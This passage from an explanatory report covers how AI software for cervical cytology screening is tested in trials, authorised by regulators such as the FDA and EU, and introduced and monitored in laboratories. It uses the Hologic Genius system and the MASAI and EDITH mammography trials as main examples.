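Each site should enrol every eligible woman between two dates, because staff who can choose will tend to leave out awkward slides. MAVARIC included some samples from colposcopy clinics to get more abnormal slides. When the researchers restricted the analysis to routine samples from women aged 25 to 64, the loss of sensitivity for CIN2+ rose from 8% to 9%.

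The manufacturer should lock the software before the first slide, and the protocol should record its version, the scanner settings and the cut-off. If the software needs an urgent fix, the researchers should report results separately for slides read before and after it. If the program adapts to each laboratory, the manufacturer must also lock the procedure for adapting it. The protocol should also say who reads the slides, how many they read in a day, and when they must look beyond the gallery.

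The trial also needs a rule for slides that the software can't read. Suppose 300 women have CIN2+, and the software rejects nine of their slides and flags 255 of the other 291. Its sensitivity is 87.6% if the rejected slides are left out and 85% if they count as misses. A laboratory would read those nine slides by hand or ask for new samples, so the fairest result for the whole pathway includes what those steps find. MAVARIC used the manual result when a machine failed to read a slide, but left out women for whom either final reading was unsatisfactory. The 2026 crossover trial used only satisfactory slides, according to ReachMD.

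The colposcopist should not know which method flagged the woman, or the grade it gave, until the examination and biopsies are over. The same biopsy rules should apply to every woman, including those whose cervix looks normal. MAVARIC did not require a biopsy from women with low-grade slides and a normal colposcopy. Its pathologists did not know which group a woman was in, but they knew her cytology grade, which could have influenced a borderline diagnosis. In a new trial, pathologists should review the biopsies without knowing any cytology or HPV result.

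To limit verification bias, a random sample of women with two negative readings should also have colposcopy. The sample will be more informative if it consists of women with HPV. Suppose that 1,700 women with HPV have two negative readings and that 3% of them, or 51, have CIN2+. A random sample of 400 would include about 12 cases, from which researchers would estimate a total between 26 and 89. This range is wide, but it puts an upper limit on how much disease both methods missed. The women would have to consent to an examination that routine care would not yet offer them.

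Researchers should then follow everyone through screening and cancer registries for at least one more round, counting any CIN3+ or cancer. Such follow-up proved useful in ARTISTIC, a British trial of HPV testing. *HPV testing compared with routine cytology in cervical screening* (2019) reports that the UK's National Screening Committee based its advice to switch to HPV testing largely on the trial's 2009 follow-up results. Further follow-up of the same women provided evidence on how long to wait between tests.

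The trial should report results by age, HPV status and site. Rebolj found that knowing a woman's HPV status can affect how cytologists read her slide, so readers using either method should have the same information. Results for single sites will be imprecise. If ten sites share 314 cases equally, a sensitivity of 85% at one of them has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Site results can therefore reveal a serious local problem but can't show non-inferiority at each site.

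### When women should be randomised

A randomised trial is necessary when software changes more than a single reading of a slide, for example when a programme reports low-scoring slides without a human check or waits longer to re-test women the software has cleared. The trial randomly assigns women to the old or new pathway and counts later cases of serious disease. It also measures things a paired study can't, such as waiting times and how staff behave when no second reading will catch their mistakes.

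The choice of outcome largely determines how large such a trial must be. The rates in the table are invented. In each row, the trial has 80% power to rule out a 25% relative increase in later disease if the true rates are equal.

| Later disease | Rate with current pathway | Rise to rule out | Women in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIN3+, among women with HPV | 2% | To 2.5% | 12,300 |
| CIN3+, among all women screened | 0.4% | To 0.5% | 62,500 |
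| Cancer, among all women screened | 0.01% | To 0.0125% | 2.5 million |

Cancer is the outcome that matters most to women, but it is too rare to be the trial's main outcome. The practical choice is CIN3+ (cervical intraepithelial neoplasia grade 3 or worse) detected later, with cancers also counted separately as a check.

### MASAI and EDITH

Breast screening has already had a trial of this kind. In the Swedish MASAI study, researchers randomised about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that enrolment ran from April 2021 to December 2022. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored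 10.

Earlier analyses of the trial showed a 44% cut in reading work and a 29% rise in cancers detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). A rise in detection can be misleading, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The main outcome was therefore interval cancer, which is cancer that appears between screening rounds after a normal result.

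Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the interval cancer results of a mammography screening trial in January 2026 (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*). The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's test for non-inferiority (HealthDay, 2026). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

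AusDoc's headline overstates the interval cancer result. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. MASAI does not establish a 12% reduction, but it gives good grounds for thinking that the AI pathway misses no more of the dangerous cancers than the old one, or at least not many more.

EDITH, a British trial, is planned to be about six times as large. University of Warwick's *Warwick Professor to lead cutting-edge trial using AI to catch breast cancer* announced nearly 700,000 participants and £11 million in government support. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres, with enrolment planned from May 2026 to November 2028.

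EDITH compares the usual reading of mammograms by two people with two ways of using AI. In one group, AI replaces the second reader. In the other, AI scores the mammogram first, and one or two people read it depending on the score. To succeed, an AI pathway must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women while recalling no more than two extra women per 1,000. The main analysis comes at the end of the trial, and a later one will add interval cancers and results from the next screening round.

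Several features of the EDITH mammography trial would suit cytology. EDITH randomises whole clinic days, and a cytology laboratory could likewise randomise batches of slides, so that staff don't switch between a gallery and a microscope from one slide to the next. Women whose mammograms the AI can't read stay in their assigned group for the analysis. Each centre receives one of several approved products at random, so the result won't depend on a single company's product. The researchers will also record how long readers have been working and how many images they read in a batch, which could show whether accuracy falls as they tire.

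### Registered studies of cytology software

The cytology studies in trial registries are much smaller, and most test only how people read slides. Syfrah (2025), which copies US registry records, describes a study of Techcyte's SureView system with a target of 4,596 ThinPrep and SurePath slides. Readers assess each slide with and without the software. The aim is to show non-inferiority when LSIL or worse counts as positive. The study also times readers to set a limit on their daily workload. However, it uses stored slides selected to fill quotas and judges readers on the cytology grade.

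Hologic's study in Düsseldorf compares Genius with manual microscopy. FindATrial's *Comparing digital and manual methods for cervical cancer screening* lists it as observational, with 3,000 women planned. A second copy of the record, *Comparison of the Hologic Genius Digital Diagnostics System With the Liquid-based Cytology*, gives the study's status as "unknown", which usually means the sponsor has stopped updating the entry.

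In the randomised part of a completed Chinese study of the AICCS grading system, researchers assigned 608 slides to the software alone, to cytopathologists, or to cytopathologists using the software (Syfrah, 2020). With about 200 slides in each group, the comparison could have detected only large differences, and it left out unsatisfactory samples.

A study now recruiting in Cameroon comes closest to testing software within a screening pathway. Clinical Trials Finder's *Digital Telecytology for Triage of HPV-Positive Women in Cameroon* describes a plan to enrol 1,800 women, who collect their own samples for an HPV test. Experts elsewhere read digital slides from some of the women with HPV, and the women can have treatment the same day. Biopsy is the reference standard for CIN2+. AI-assisted reading is only a secondary aim, and there will probably be few cases of CIN2+, about 45 if a fifth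 of the women have HPV and an eighth of those have CIN2+.

None of these studies randomises women between an AI pathway and an existing one. The British Association for Cytopathology reports that the evidence for time savings from Genius in England still comes from the model by Wilson and colleagues, who recommend real-world NHS studies to confirm it. IBMS (2026) wants every technology to meet the same evidence requirements. The 2,500 double-read slides in the earlier table would be a feasible start, since England already tests women for HPV first.

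### What authors should report

Accuracy studies, early clinical use and randomised trials have separate reporting checklists. These cover only how a study is described, so a weak study can satisfy every item. For example, a paper may properly report that nobody with two negative readings had a biopsy, but reporting this does not improve its estimate of sensitivity.

STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, including silent running and paired studies. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added or changed 18 items in an older checklist. Authors should describe the datasets, the AI test and how they evaluated it, and consider whether the test works less well for some groups of people. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes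 an item for reporting the test's intended use and its place in the existing or new workflow. A cytology study should therefore state whether the software reads slides alone or helps a cytologist, and whether the slides come from all screened women or only those with HPV.

DECIDE-AI is for the first small studies in which staff act on the software's output. It has 17 AI-specific reporting items and ten general ones. Authors should report how they trained the users, how often users followed the software's advice, what errors occurred and whether anyone changed the software during the study. A laboratory could run such a study between silent running and a large trial, to find out whether cytologists use the gallery as its makers intended.

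CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials, and SPIRIT-AI adds 15 to the one for trial protocols. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* lists the main additions as the algorithm version, the handling of input data, the way people and AI work together, and an analysis of errors. In a cytology trial, the error analysis should follow MAVARIC's reviewers in separating slides on which the software failed to show the abnormal cells from those on which the reader saw but dismissed them.

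## Obtaining regulatory authorisation

In the United States, a company can sell cytology software without first running a trial like MAVARIC. FDA authorised Genius based on leftover samples graded by an expert panel, with no biopsies and no follow-up of the women. That was enough because Hologic, the maker of Genius, asked only for permission to sell it for showing cells to a cytologist. Regulators judge a device against its intended use, the maker's formal statement of what the device does and who will use it, so changing a few words of that statement can change all the evidence required.

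### What the software may decide

FDA's *Points to Consider* (1994), written for the first generation of cervical cytology machines, already asked makers to say whether a device was for initial diagnosis, confirmation, screening or monitoring. They also had to say whether its users would be cytotechnologists, pathologists, other clinicians or laypeople. Most current programs have one of three uses:

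| Intended use | Who can catch the software's miss | Evidence this calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Show selected cells to a reader, who grades the slide | The reader, by looking beyond the gallery | Readers' accuracy with and without the software |
| Rank slides, all of which a reader then examines | The reader, if low-ranked slides still get a proper reading | The same, plus accuracy on low-ranked slides |
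| Report some or all slides without a reader | Nobody until the woman's next test | The software's own accuracy against biopsy, and later disease in women it cleared |

The second use can turn into the third without any change to the software. If a laboratory's staff spend only ten seconds on each low-ranked slide, the program is in effect reporting those slides.

Hologic's Genius system belongs in the first row of the table. In its instructions, Hologic (2024) warns that the gallery does not display objects in order of importance, so the reader must look at all of them. The company has not evaluated reading from the whole digital image without the gallery, so the evidence does not cover laboratories that use the scanner as an ordinary digital microscope, even though the equipment allows it.

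### The Genius decision

US law puts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class II devices must meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, the most demanding route. A new type of device starts in Class III automatically. The maker can ask FDA to move it to a lower class through a De Novo request, arguing that special controls are enough to keep it safe.

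FDA received the request to authorise Genius on 27 August 2021 and granted it on 31 January 2024, 29 months later (RegDataLab, *510(k) DEN210035*). FDA usually aims to decide such requests within 150 days, not counting the time a maker takes to answer questions. In granting the request, FDA put Genius in Class II and created a new device type under 21 CFR 864.3900.

The older ThinPrep Imaging System needed premarket approval, which it received in 2003. According to Innolitics' *ThinPrep (R) Imaging System*, that machine picks 22 fields of view, and the cytologist must review the entire slide if any of them looks abnormal. With Genius, the reader can grade an abnormal slide from the gallery and decides how much of the rest to examine. The newer system therefore relies more on its software, yet it was authorised through the lighter route. This is understandable because a device's class depends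 on whether FDA thinks it knows how to control the risks, and by 2024 the agency had two decades of experience with such machines.

FDA names two risks, each of which could cause a false negative or a false positive:

| Risk | Special controls, in outline |
|---|---|
| The device makes errors in presenting abnormal cells in the gallery | Design testing, including studies and a risk analysis; labelling that covers limitations, how the device works, test methods and performance |
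| The user misinterprets the images or operates the device incorrectly | The same, plus user training |

The binding wording is in FDA's letter to Hologic. The published code did not yet include it in August 2026, when the subpart reproduced in eCFR's *Pathology Instrumentation and Accessories* had no section 864.3900. The subpart did contain section 864.3750, which covers software that analyses tissue slides and sets out the same kinds of control. Those rules don't bind Genius, but they are useful for assessing its file.

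| Required of tissue-slide software | What the Genius file contains |
|---|---|
| Training slides that represent the conditions expected in use | No description of the training slides in FDA's summary |
| Tests of whether the software picks out the right areas | 30 abnormal slides, each scanned nine times |
| Repeatability across operators, scanners and sites | Three readers and three scanners, at one site |
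| A study of the intended users with and without the software | 12 pairs of readers at four laboratories |
| Labelling that describes when the device may fail | Advice to review the whole gallery and return to the glass slide if in doubt |

The first gap matters most to a buyer, who can't tell from the summary whether Hologic trained the program on slides like theirs.

FDA concluded that the probable benefits outweighed the risks, provided that laboratories follow the labelling. It presented the pooled gain in sensitivity for HSIL and cancer as a 28.8% reduction in readings graded too low, although nearly all of that gain came from one laboratory. FDA also noted that it had no information on patients' views.

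### Focus, colour and repeatability

Before the reader study, Hologic had to show that the scanner produces the same image each time. It used 18 slides, three from each of six diagnostic groups. It scanned them on three scanners, three times on one scanner, and three times with a recalibration between runs. It then compared the images by structural similarity, which combines brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. All the results were above the required 0.9.

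The company tested focus by counting slides that failed the scanner's automatic check, looking for blurred regions by eye, and estimating how many blurred slides the check would catch. It tested colour by comparing scanners, displays and repeated calibrations. The FDA reports that both sets of results met the acceptance criteria but publishes neither the criteria nor the results, so laboratories can't look up how often the check misses a blurred slide.

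The test of selected cells is more informative. Cytologists found something abnormal in every gallery from an abnormal slide, but not always the most severe abnormality. In 8% of readings of the five cancer slides, they found no object they would call cancer. In 16% of readings of the five normal slides, they marked at least one object as abnormal. The program's cell count varied by only 0.6% between scans on one machine and 2.7% between machines. Hologic also watched 15 users work through simulated tasks at the review station.

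All of this applies to the system as tested, including its monitor. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Hologic Genius Review Station* (2026) records that users at some laboratories had switched off a display-management program and altered calibration settings. In March 2026 Hologic wrote to customers about all 1,200 monitors in circulation and told them not to read slides on an altered monitor until the company or its service provider had restored it. FDA attributed the problem to software design, presumably because the software let users change settings that were assumed to be fixed when the system was authorised.

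### The 510(k) route for later systems

The Genius decision makes authorisation easier for the next company, because FDA now lists the 510(k) as the submission type for this kind of device. In a 510(k), the maker argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The new product must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness.

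No company has yet succeeded by this route. As of September 2026, FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* record lists only one premarket decision for the device type, Hologic's own. The record's definition of the type covers Pap test specimens in general, including conventional smears, while Genius takes only ThinPrep slides. A program for SurePath slides could therefore probably use the route, and Techcyte's registered study of ThinPrep and SurePath slides looks suited to it. Urine software could not use it, because the definition covers only Pap tests. A program that reports slides by itself could not use it either, because the definition requires the device to assist a user in making the diagnosis.

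The weakness of the 510(k) is that small losses in sensitivity can add up. If each new product may be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, the third product after Genius could be six points less sensitive than Genius even though all three passed their comparisons. Requiring every applicant to test readers with and without its software would prevent this, because unaided reading does not change with each new product.

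### Locked algorithms and change plans

Hologic may sell only version 1.0.16.0 of the Genius algorithm, which does not learn from the slides it reads. A locked program gives the same result for the same image, so a validation study stays relevant. But any faults also remain, so if Hologic found that the program often missed one kind of gland cell, it would have to retrain the program. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission.

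Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in December 2022, more than a year after Hologic had applied. In its original submission, a maker can include a plan that describes future changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without asking again. FDA has already included such a plan in its definition of one kind of radiology software, according to the eCFR.

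For cytology, a change plan might let the maker reset the cut-off for a new batch of stain. The plan would state the range within which the cut-off may move, the number of slides used to set it, and the lowest acceptable sensitivity on a separate set that includes biopsy-confirmed disease. Smart-CCS, which adapts to each centre's unlabelled slides, would be much harder to cover, since the maker can't test every version in advance. A change plan also can't cover turning a gallery into an autonomous reader, because that changes the intended use.

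### Programs that a laboratory builds for itself

US laboratories have long designed tests for their own use without FDA review. In 2024 FDA issued a rule to end this exemption in stages. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025, holding that such tests are professional services and not devices. FDA withdrew the rule that September. A laboratory that develops a slide-reading program for its own patients therefore has a good argument that it doesn't need FDA authorisation, although the case was not about image-reading software. A company that sells such a program to laboratories still needs authorisation.

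The laboratory must still comply with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the federal law on laboratory quality. Before reporting results, it must establish the accuracy and precision of its own test or of any authorised system it has modified, for instance by running Genius on slides from another preparation kit. But CLIA sets no minimum sensitivity for such a program and doesn't require biopsies.

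This may change. Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* reports that two federal agencies asked for comments in July 2026 on how laboratories should validate tests that FDA has not reviewed. One of them is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which enforces CLIA. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *The Future of Lab Compliance* reports that the agencies also asked how laboratories validate and monitor AI that interprets tissue slides, and whether CLIA should cover firms that only analyse data. A request for comments does not itself change the rules, but the questions suggest that the agencies see gaps.

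### What a program without a reader would have to prove

The Genius file would be of little help to a company that wanted its software to report slides without a human reader. Genius does not classify slides, so no study in the file tests automated classification. The company would first have to fix a cut-off and show the program's own sensitivity and specificity, including for glandular disease. It would also have to show that the program rejects slides that are blurred, badly stained or have too few cells, since no reader would catch them.

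The reference standard would have to be biopsy instead of a panel of slide readers, ideally in a paired study like the one outlined in the last section. The company would also have to follow up the women the program had cleared. If none of 3,700 such women developed CIN3+, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.

*AICyte‐alone capabilities as an independent screener for triaging cervical cytology* (2024) shows how far current evidence falls short. It tested software on 163,848 past cases from four Chinese hospital systems, using a cut-off meant to exclude about half of them from human review. Of the slides the software excluded, 98.8% had originally been read as negative. If it excluded exactly half, about 980 excluded slides had not been read as negative. The study is large, but it compared the software with earlier cytology results, not biopsies.

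FDA has accepted autonomous decisions before. In 1998 it granted premarket approval for AutoPap, FocalPoint's predecessor, to mark up to 25% of slides as needing no further review. In 2018 it gave a De Novo authorisation to IDx-DR, which detects diabetic damage to the retina without a specialist. Abràmoff and colleagues had tested IDx-DR prospectively on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, judging it against an independent reading centre. Its sensitivity was 87.2%, against a preset minimum of 85%, and its specificity was 90.7%, against a preset minimum of 82.5%. A cervical program would need a far larger study, because CIN3+ is much rarer among women at screening than diabetic eye disease is among people with diabetes.

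### The European Union

In the EU, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) has governed diagnostic software since May 2022. It sorts products into four classes, from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). Tests for screening, diagnosing or staging cancer are in Class C, so cytology software is too, whether it assists a reader or replaces one. A general-purpose slide scanner is usually in Class A. Before a Class C product can carry the CE mark, a notified body (a private organisation that a government has designated to assess products) must review the maker's quality system and evidence. The evidence must cover the test's scientific basis, technical performance and clinical performance.

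A product can carry a CE mark without having had such a review. Under the earlier directive, makers of most diagnostic tests declared compliance themselves. A Class C product declared in this way before May 2022 can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if its maker met a series of deadlines, the last in September 2026, and has not significantly changed the product. A buyer should therefore ask for the notified body's certificate.

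The permitted use in Europe can also differ from that in the United States. Hologic (2025) announced in November that the CE marking for Genius now covers imaging and reviewing tissue as well as cells. In the United States, Genius is authorised only for ThinPrep Pap slides. For the cervical program, Hologic (2023) refers European users to a summary of safety and performance in EUDAMED, the EU device database. The IVDR requires this public summary for Class C and D products, and it is the obvious place to check what a manufacturer has shown.

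Hospitals may also build their own programs, as in the United States, but from the end of 2030 they will have to justify why no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

The AI Act adds further duties for high-risk AI. AI is high-risk if a product law such as the IVDR requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for Class C software. The maker must show that its training and test data are suitable and representative, keep technical records, build in logging, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Laboratories must assign trained staff to that oversight and keep the logs for at least six months. The Act also allows for change plans, so a change that the maker specified at the first assessment does not trigger a new assessment.

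As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays this to 2 August 2028. A system on sale by the starting date comes under the high-risk rules only if its maker later changes the design significantly. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed that most of these duties should no longer apply directly to medical devices, arguing that device law already covers much of what they require.

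### The United Kingdom, China and Japan

Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, based on the old EU directive. Under them, the maker of cervical cytology software can declare, without outside review, that the product complies. Great Britain also accepts CE-marked diagnostic products, at least until June 2030, while Northern Ireland follows the EU rules. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has proposed risk classes closer to the EU's. For now, legal permission to sell the software in Great Britain is weak evidence that it works, and the screening programme's own evaluation matters more.

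China's National Medical Products Administration sorts medical devices into three classes. Guidance from 2021 puts AI software in Class III if it helps doctors make decisions, for example by identifying lesions, and its algorithm is not yet well established in medicine. Software that only processes images or organises work is in Class II, which provincial regulators handle for domestic products. A maker can therefore hold a valid registration for a scanner or image viewer but none for the program that grades cells. The registration certificate states the permitted use, and a hospital should read it before relying on a claim that a system is "approved".

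In Japan, the health ministry approves new kinds of diagnostic software after a review by the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency. Japan has had its own version of the change plan, IDATEN, since 2020, and has offered two-step approval for software since 2023. The maker first gets approval for a limited claim, such as measuring or displaying something, and can apply for a clinical claim after collecting evidence in use. The two-step route might suit Nitta and colleagues' tomography system, which counts abnormal cells well but has no tested cut-off for deciding whether to recall a woman.

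All these regulators belong to the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) treats validation as one stage in a sequence from planning and data collection to deployment, monitoring and evaluation of real-world performance. IMDRF guidance isn't law, but members often base their own rules on it.

### Permission to sell, adoption and payment

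Authorisation allows a company to sell a product but doesn't oblige anyone to use or pay for it. The United States has no single national screening programme, so adoption is largely up to laboratories. Quest Diagnostics, one of the largest, has chosen to introduce Genius and promotes it in *Learn more about digital cytology* as the first and only system of its kind with FDA authorisation. In countries with organised programmes, public bodies decide. The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers on major changes to screening, and Ireland's national laboratory is running its own tests of Genius although the system already has a CE mark.

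Laboratory law can also forbid something that device law allows. FDA's review of Genius covered remote connections, including the recommended network speed. CMS had tolerated remote reading of digital cytology slides, but it ended this policy on 23 March 2026, according to CAP's *CMS issues new CLIA guidance for labs*. ASCP (2026), a professional society for pathologists and laboratory staff, explains that each remote location where slides are read now needs its own CLIA certificate. ASCP has asked CMS to reconsider, arguing that the law does not require pathologists to interpret slides inside a laboratory. A hospital that bought Genius so that its pathologists could work from home would be unable to use it as planned, even though the system is fully authorised.

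Payment in the United States is also unsettled. Discoveries in Health Policy's *OPPS Rule* (2026) reports that CMS has proposed moving software-intensive tests off Medicare's laboratory fee schedule, and perhaps out of CLIA, into a new category called Software as a Medical Service. The report's example is software that predicts cancer recurrence from tissue slides, so the effect on cervical cytology is unclear. The College of American Pathologists and the panel that assigns US billing codes want the opposite, with more proof that a certified laboratory is responsible for each such analysis. A company could therefore meet all of FDA's requirements and still not know how, or whether, Medicare would pay separately for its software.

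### Monitoring afterwards or outcomes first

Those who favour faster authorisation can point to the drawbacks of waiting. The algorithm that Hologic could sell from January 2024 was already in use in 2021. A trial with three years of follow-up would have delayed it further, and by then the company might have had a better but untested version. Many places are short of cytologists, so the alternative to imperfect software may be a long wait for a result. A human reader still makes the decision, and in HPV-first programmes a woman whose slide looks normal is tested again soon. Routine use would also produce far more data than any trial could.

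But those data are only useful if someone links slides to later disease, and ordinary safety reporting doesn't do this. FDA's record for Genius lists five adverse event reports in 2026. Two concerned inadequate instructions, and none involved a known effect on a patient. Staff can report a failed monitor, but they rarely know when a gallery has left out an abnormal cell. Incident reports would not have revealed the 8% loss of CIN2+ in MAVARIC, where one of the two machines had held FDA approval since 2003. The loss became apparent only because readers examined the same slides with and without the machines. Once a laboratory has replaced its microscopes and lost its experienced screeners, it is much harder to run such a comparison or return to reading slides by microscope.

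The evidence needed before authorisation depends on the intended use. For software that shows a reader a gallery of cells from HPV-positive women, a good reader study is probably enough at first, provided the authorisation requires the manufacturer to link results to a cancer registry and report by a set date, and ends if missed disease reaches a set level. FDA's summary of the Genius decision mentions no such requirements. Software that clears slides without a reader should have outcome data before it is authorised, because every woman whose disease it misses will be given a normal result.

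## Introducing a system in a laboratory and monitoring it

Readers at one of the four laboratories in the US study of Genius became less sensitive with it, and the study could not show why. The same could happen at a laboratory that buys the system. Under the US rules in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, a laboratory must show that it can match the manufacturer's accuracy and precision before it reports results from an authorised test. It must then keep monitoring quality and correct any problems. The rules let the laboratory decide how many slides this takes.

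### From the first local slides to live use

An ordinary week's slides include too few abnormal ones to test sensitivity, so the laboratory should start with a panel of slides whose diagnoses are known. In *Assessment of the efficacy and accuracy of cervical cytology screening*, Elishaev and Zhao used 890 previously diagnosed ThinPrep slides from all the Bethesda categories to test Genius before putting it into routine use.

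Even a good panel can reveal only a large loss of sensitivity. If readers examine 100 slides from women with biopsy-confirmed high-grade disease, both at the microscope and with the software, and the two readings disagree on 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity is about plus or minus six percentage points. A workable rule would be to stop if readers miss at least five more of the 100 with the software than at the microscope. This would wrongly stop about one in 12 systems that are as good as the microscope. It would catch more than nine in ten of those that lower sensitivity by ten points, assuming the two readings disagree on 15% of slides.

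For every missed slide, the laboratory should also check whether the gallery included the abnormal cells, because more training will not help if they were left out.

The laboratory needs to test each reader separately, because accuracy with Genius varied widely among the 12 cytologists in the US study. Some of the test slides should have galleries that omit the abnormal cells, since automation bias may stop a reader from looking beyond the gallery. Anyone who is still less accurate with Genius than with the microscope after retraining should keep using the microscope.

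Next, the laboratory reads its routine slides with both the new system and its established method for a while, and continues to report the results from the established method. Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, describe such a test at a large laboratory in Dallas. Two pairs of readers, each pair consisting of a cytologist and a pathologist, examined 1,500 consecutive slides with the older ThinPrep Imaging System and with Genius, in different orders and two weeks apart.

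| | ThinPrep Imaging System | Genius |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cytologist time per slide | 133 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Slides called ASC-US or worse | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| Originally abnormal slides called abnormal, of 87 | 66 | 74 |
| Originally negative slides called negative, of 1,402 | 1,348 | 1,290 |
| Slides sent to a pathologist | 153 | 247 |

The team had decided in advance that a rise of more than two percentage points in abnormal results would matter. Because the laboratory usually called about 10% of slides abnormal, they set the ceiling at 12%. Genius stayed under that ceiling by calling about 10% of the study slides abnormal, but the older system called only 6.3% of the same slides abnormal, so the rise was 3.7 points. A laboratory should therefore set its limit on the difference between the two methods, measured on the same slides.

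Murphy and colleagues suggest that inexperience with Genius may explain part of the rise. A laboratory can find out by continuing the parallel run until the rate settles. The study included only four HSIL slides, so even if the readers had found all four, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would have extended to 60%. The study had no biopsy results, and two of its eight authors worked for Hologic.

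The laboratory also needs rules for when readers should return to the microscope. FDA tells them to examine the glass slide if they are uncertain, but a reader who has overlooked something may feel certain. Better triggers include poor focus, a cell count near 5,000, crowded gland cells, a previous high-grade result, or a normal-looking gallery from a woman with HPV16. Readers will still miss some abnormalities on the glass slide. In the US study, teams called slides with atypical glandular cells negative in seven of 21 reviews with either method.

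The limits below are suggestions, and each laboratory should fix its own before it begins.

| Step | Result that should stop the rollout |
|---|---|
| Known slides | At least five extra misses per 100 high-grade slides, or an unexplained gallery with no abnormal cells from such a slide |
| Reader training | Several readers still less accurate than at the microscope |
| Parallel running | Abnormal results up by more than two points, unless biopsies show that the extra referrals find enough disease |
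| Rules for returning to the microscope | Readers ignore the triggers, or return so often that they save no time |
| Live use on part of the workload | A missed cancer or HSIL whose cells were absent from the gallery, until the laboratory knows why |

### How many slides a day

US law limits a cytologist to 100 slides in 24 hours, read over no less than eight hours, with a proportionately lower limit for part-time readers. In a comment to a federal advisory committee, Roberson (2012) quotes the rule's description of this limit as "an absolute maximum" and not a performance target. The laboratory must set a limit for each person based on performance and review it at least every six months. Roberson points out that the rule predates automated screening and asks for more flexibility.

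FDA counts a Genius review as half a slide, a full manual review as one, and both together as one and a half. A cytologist can therefore review up to 200 galleries a day, with an average of 144 seconds for each. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that FDA and other bodies had agreed on the same weights for earlier machines. Unlike Genius, those machines required a full manual review of any slide that looked abnormal. If 10% of slides needed a full manual review, the daily limit was 166 instead of 200.

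The weights also discourage readers from checking the glass slides, because each check uses as much of the allowance as two more galleries. A laboratory that sets production targets should exempt these checks from those targets.

The limited evidence for 200 a day comes from the 12 cytologists in the US study, whose median review times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds. FDA found that median time was almost unrelated to sensitivity ($r^2$ = 0.003) and weakly related to specificity ($r^2$ = 0.180), and concluded that the data did not show an effect of reading time on accuracy.

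Twelve people are too few to rule out such an effect. A line fitted to the published figures suggests that reading a minute faster makes almost no difference to sensitivity, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about seven points to a gain of about seven. The comparison is also between different people, and a skilled cytologist may be both fast and accurate but still miss more when hurried. The slowest of the 12 had the highest sensitivity and the lowest specificity, which may reflect that reader's caution more than their speed.

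FDA made the comparison only with ASC-US as the threshold, so it does not show how reading speed relates to missed HSIL. The cytologists also did not work on the study full time, so it did not test anyone at 200 slides a day for weeks. FDA's summary gives no microscope times for the same readers, so it is hard to judge whether reviewing a gallery is half the work.

A laboratory could start readers well below 200 slides a day and compare each reader's results early and late in the day. New York is stricter than federal law. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) limits readers to 80 cervical slides a day, or 96 for an experienced reader with the director's approval. It also requires an assessment every three months during a reader's first year with a screening device. In August 2026 the department proposed raising the limit to 100 but keeping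 the assessments.

### What to monitor after going live

US laboratories already have to re-read at least 10% of negative slides, compare serious cytology results with biopsies, and review a woman's negative slides from the past five years when she is found to have HSIL or cancer. Each of these checks needs some adjustment for a gallery system.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
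| Rates of each Bethesda category, by reader | A changed threshold, or too many unsatisfactory slides | Missed disease, if extra false positives replace it in the totals |
| Re-reading of negative slides | Abnormal cells that the first reader overlooked | The same cells again, if the second reader uses the same gallery |
| Comparison with biopsies | Too many false alarms | Disease in women who had no biopsy |
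| Earlier slides from women with HSIL or cancer | Whether the gallery showed the abnormal cells | Recent problems, because the disease may take years to appear |

The second reader should examine the glass slide or the whole image. When a laboratory reviews earlier slides, it can tell whether the software or the reader was at fault only if it kept the original gallery and recorded the software version. The reviewers should see these slides mixed with others from healthy women, to limit the hindsight bias that affected the Irish audit.

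Other results can change too. In the US study, teams reported signs of bacterial vaginosis in 9.6% of reviews with Genius and 6.3% of reviews under the microscope. The study had no reference standard for these findings, so the extra ones could be correct, or they could be false positives that lead to needless treatment.

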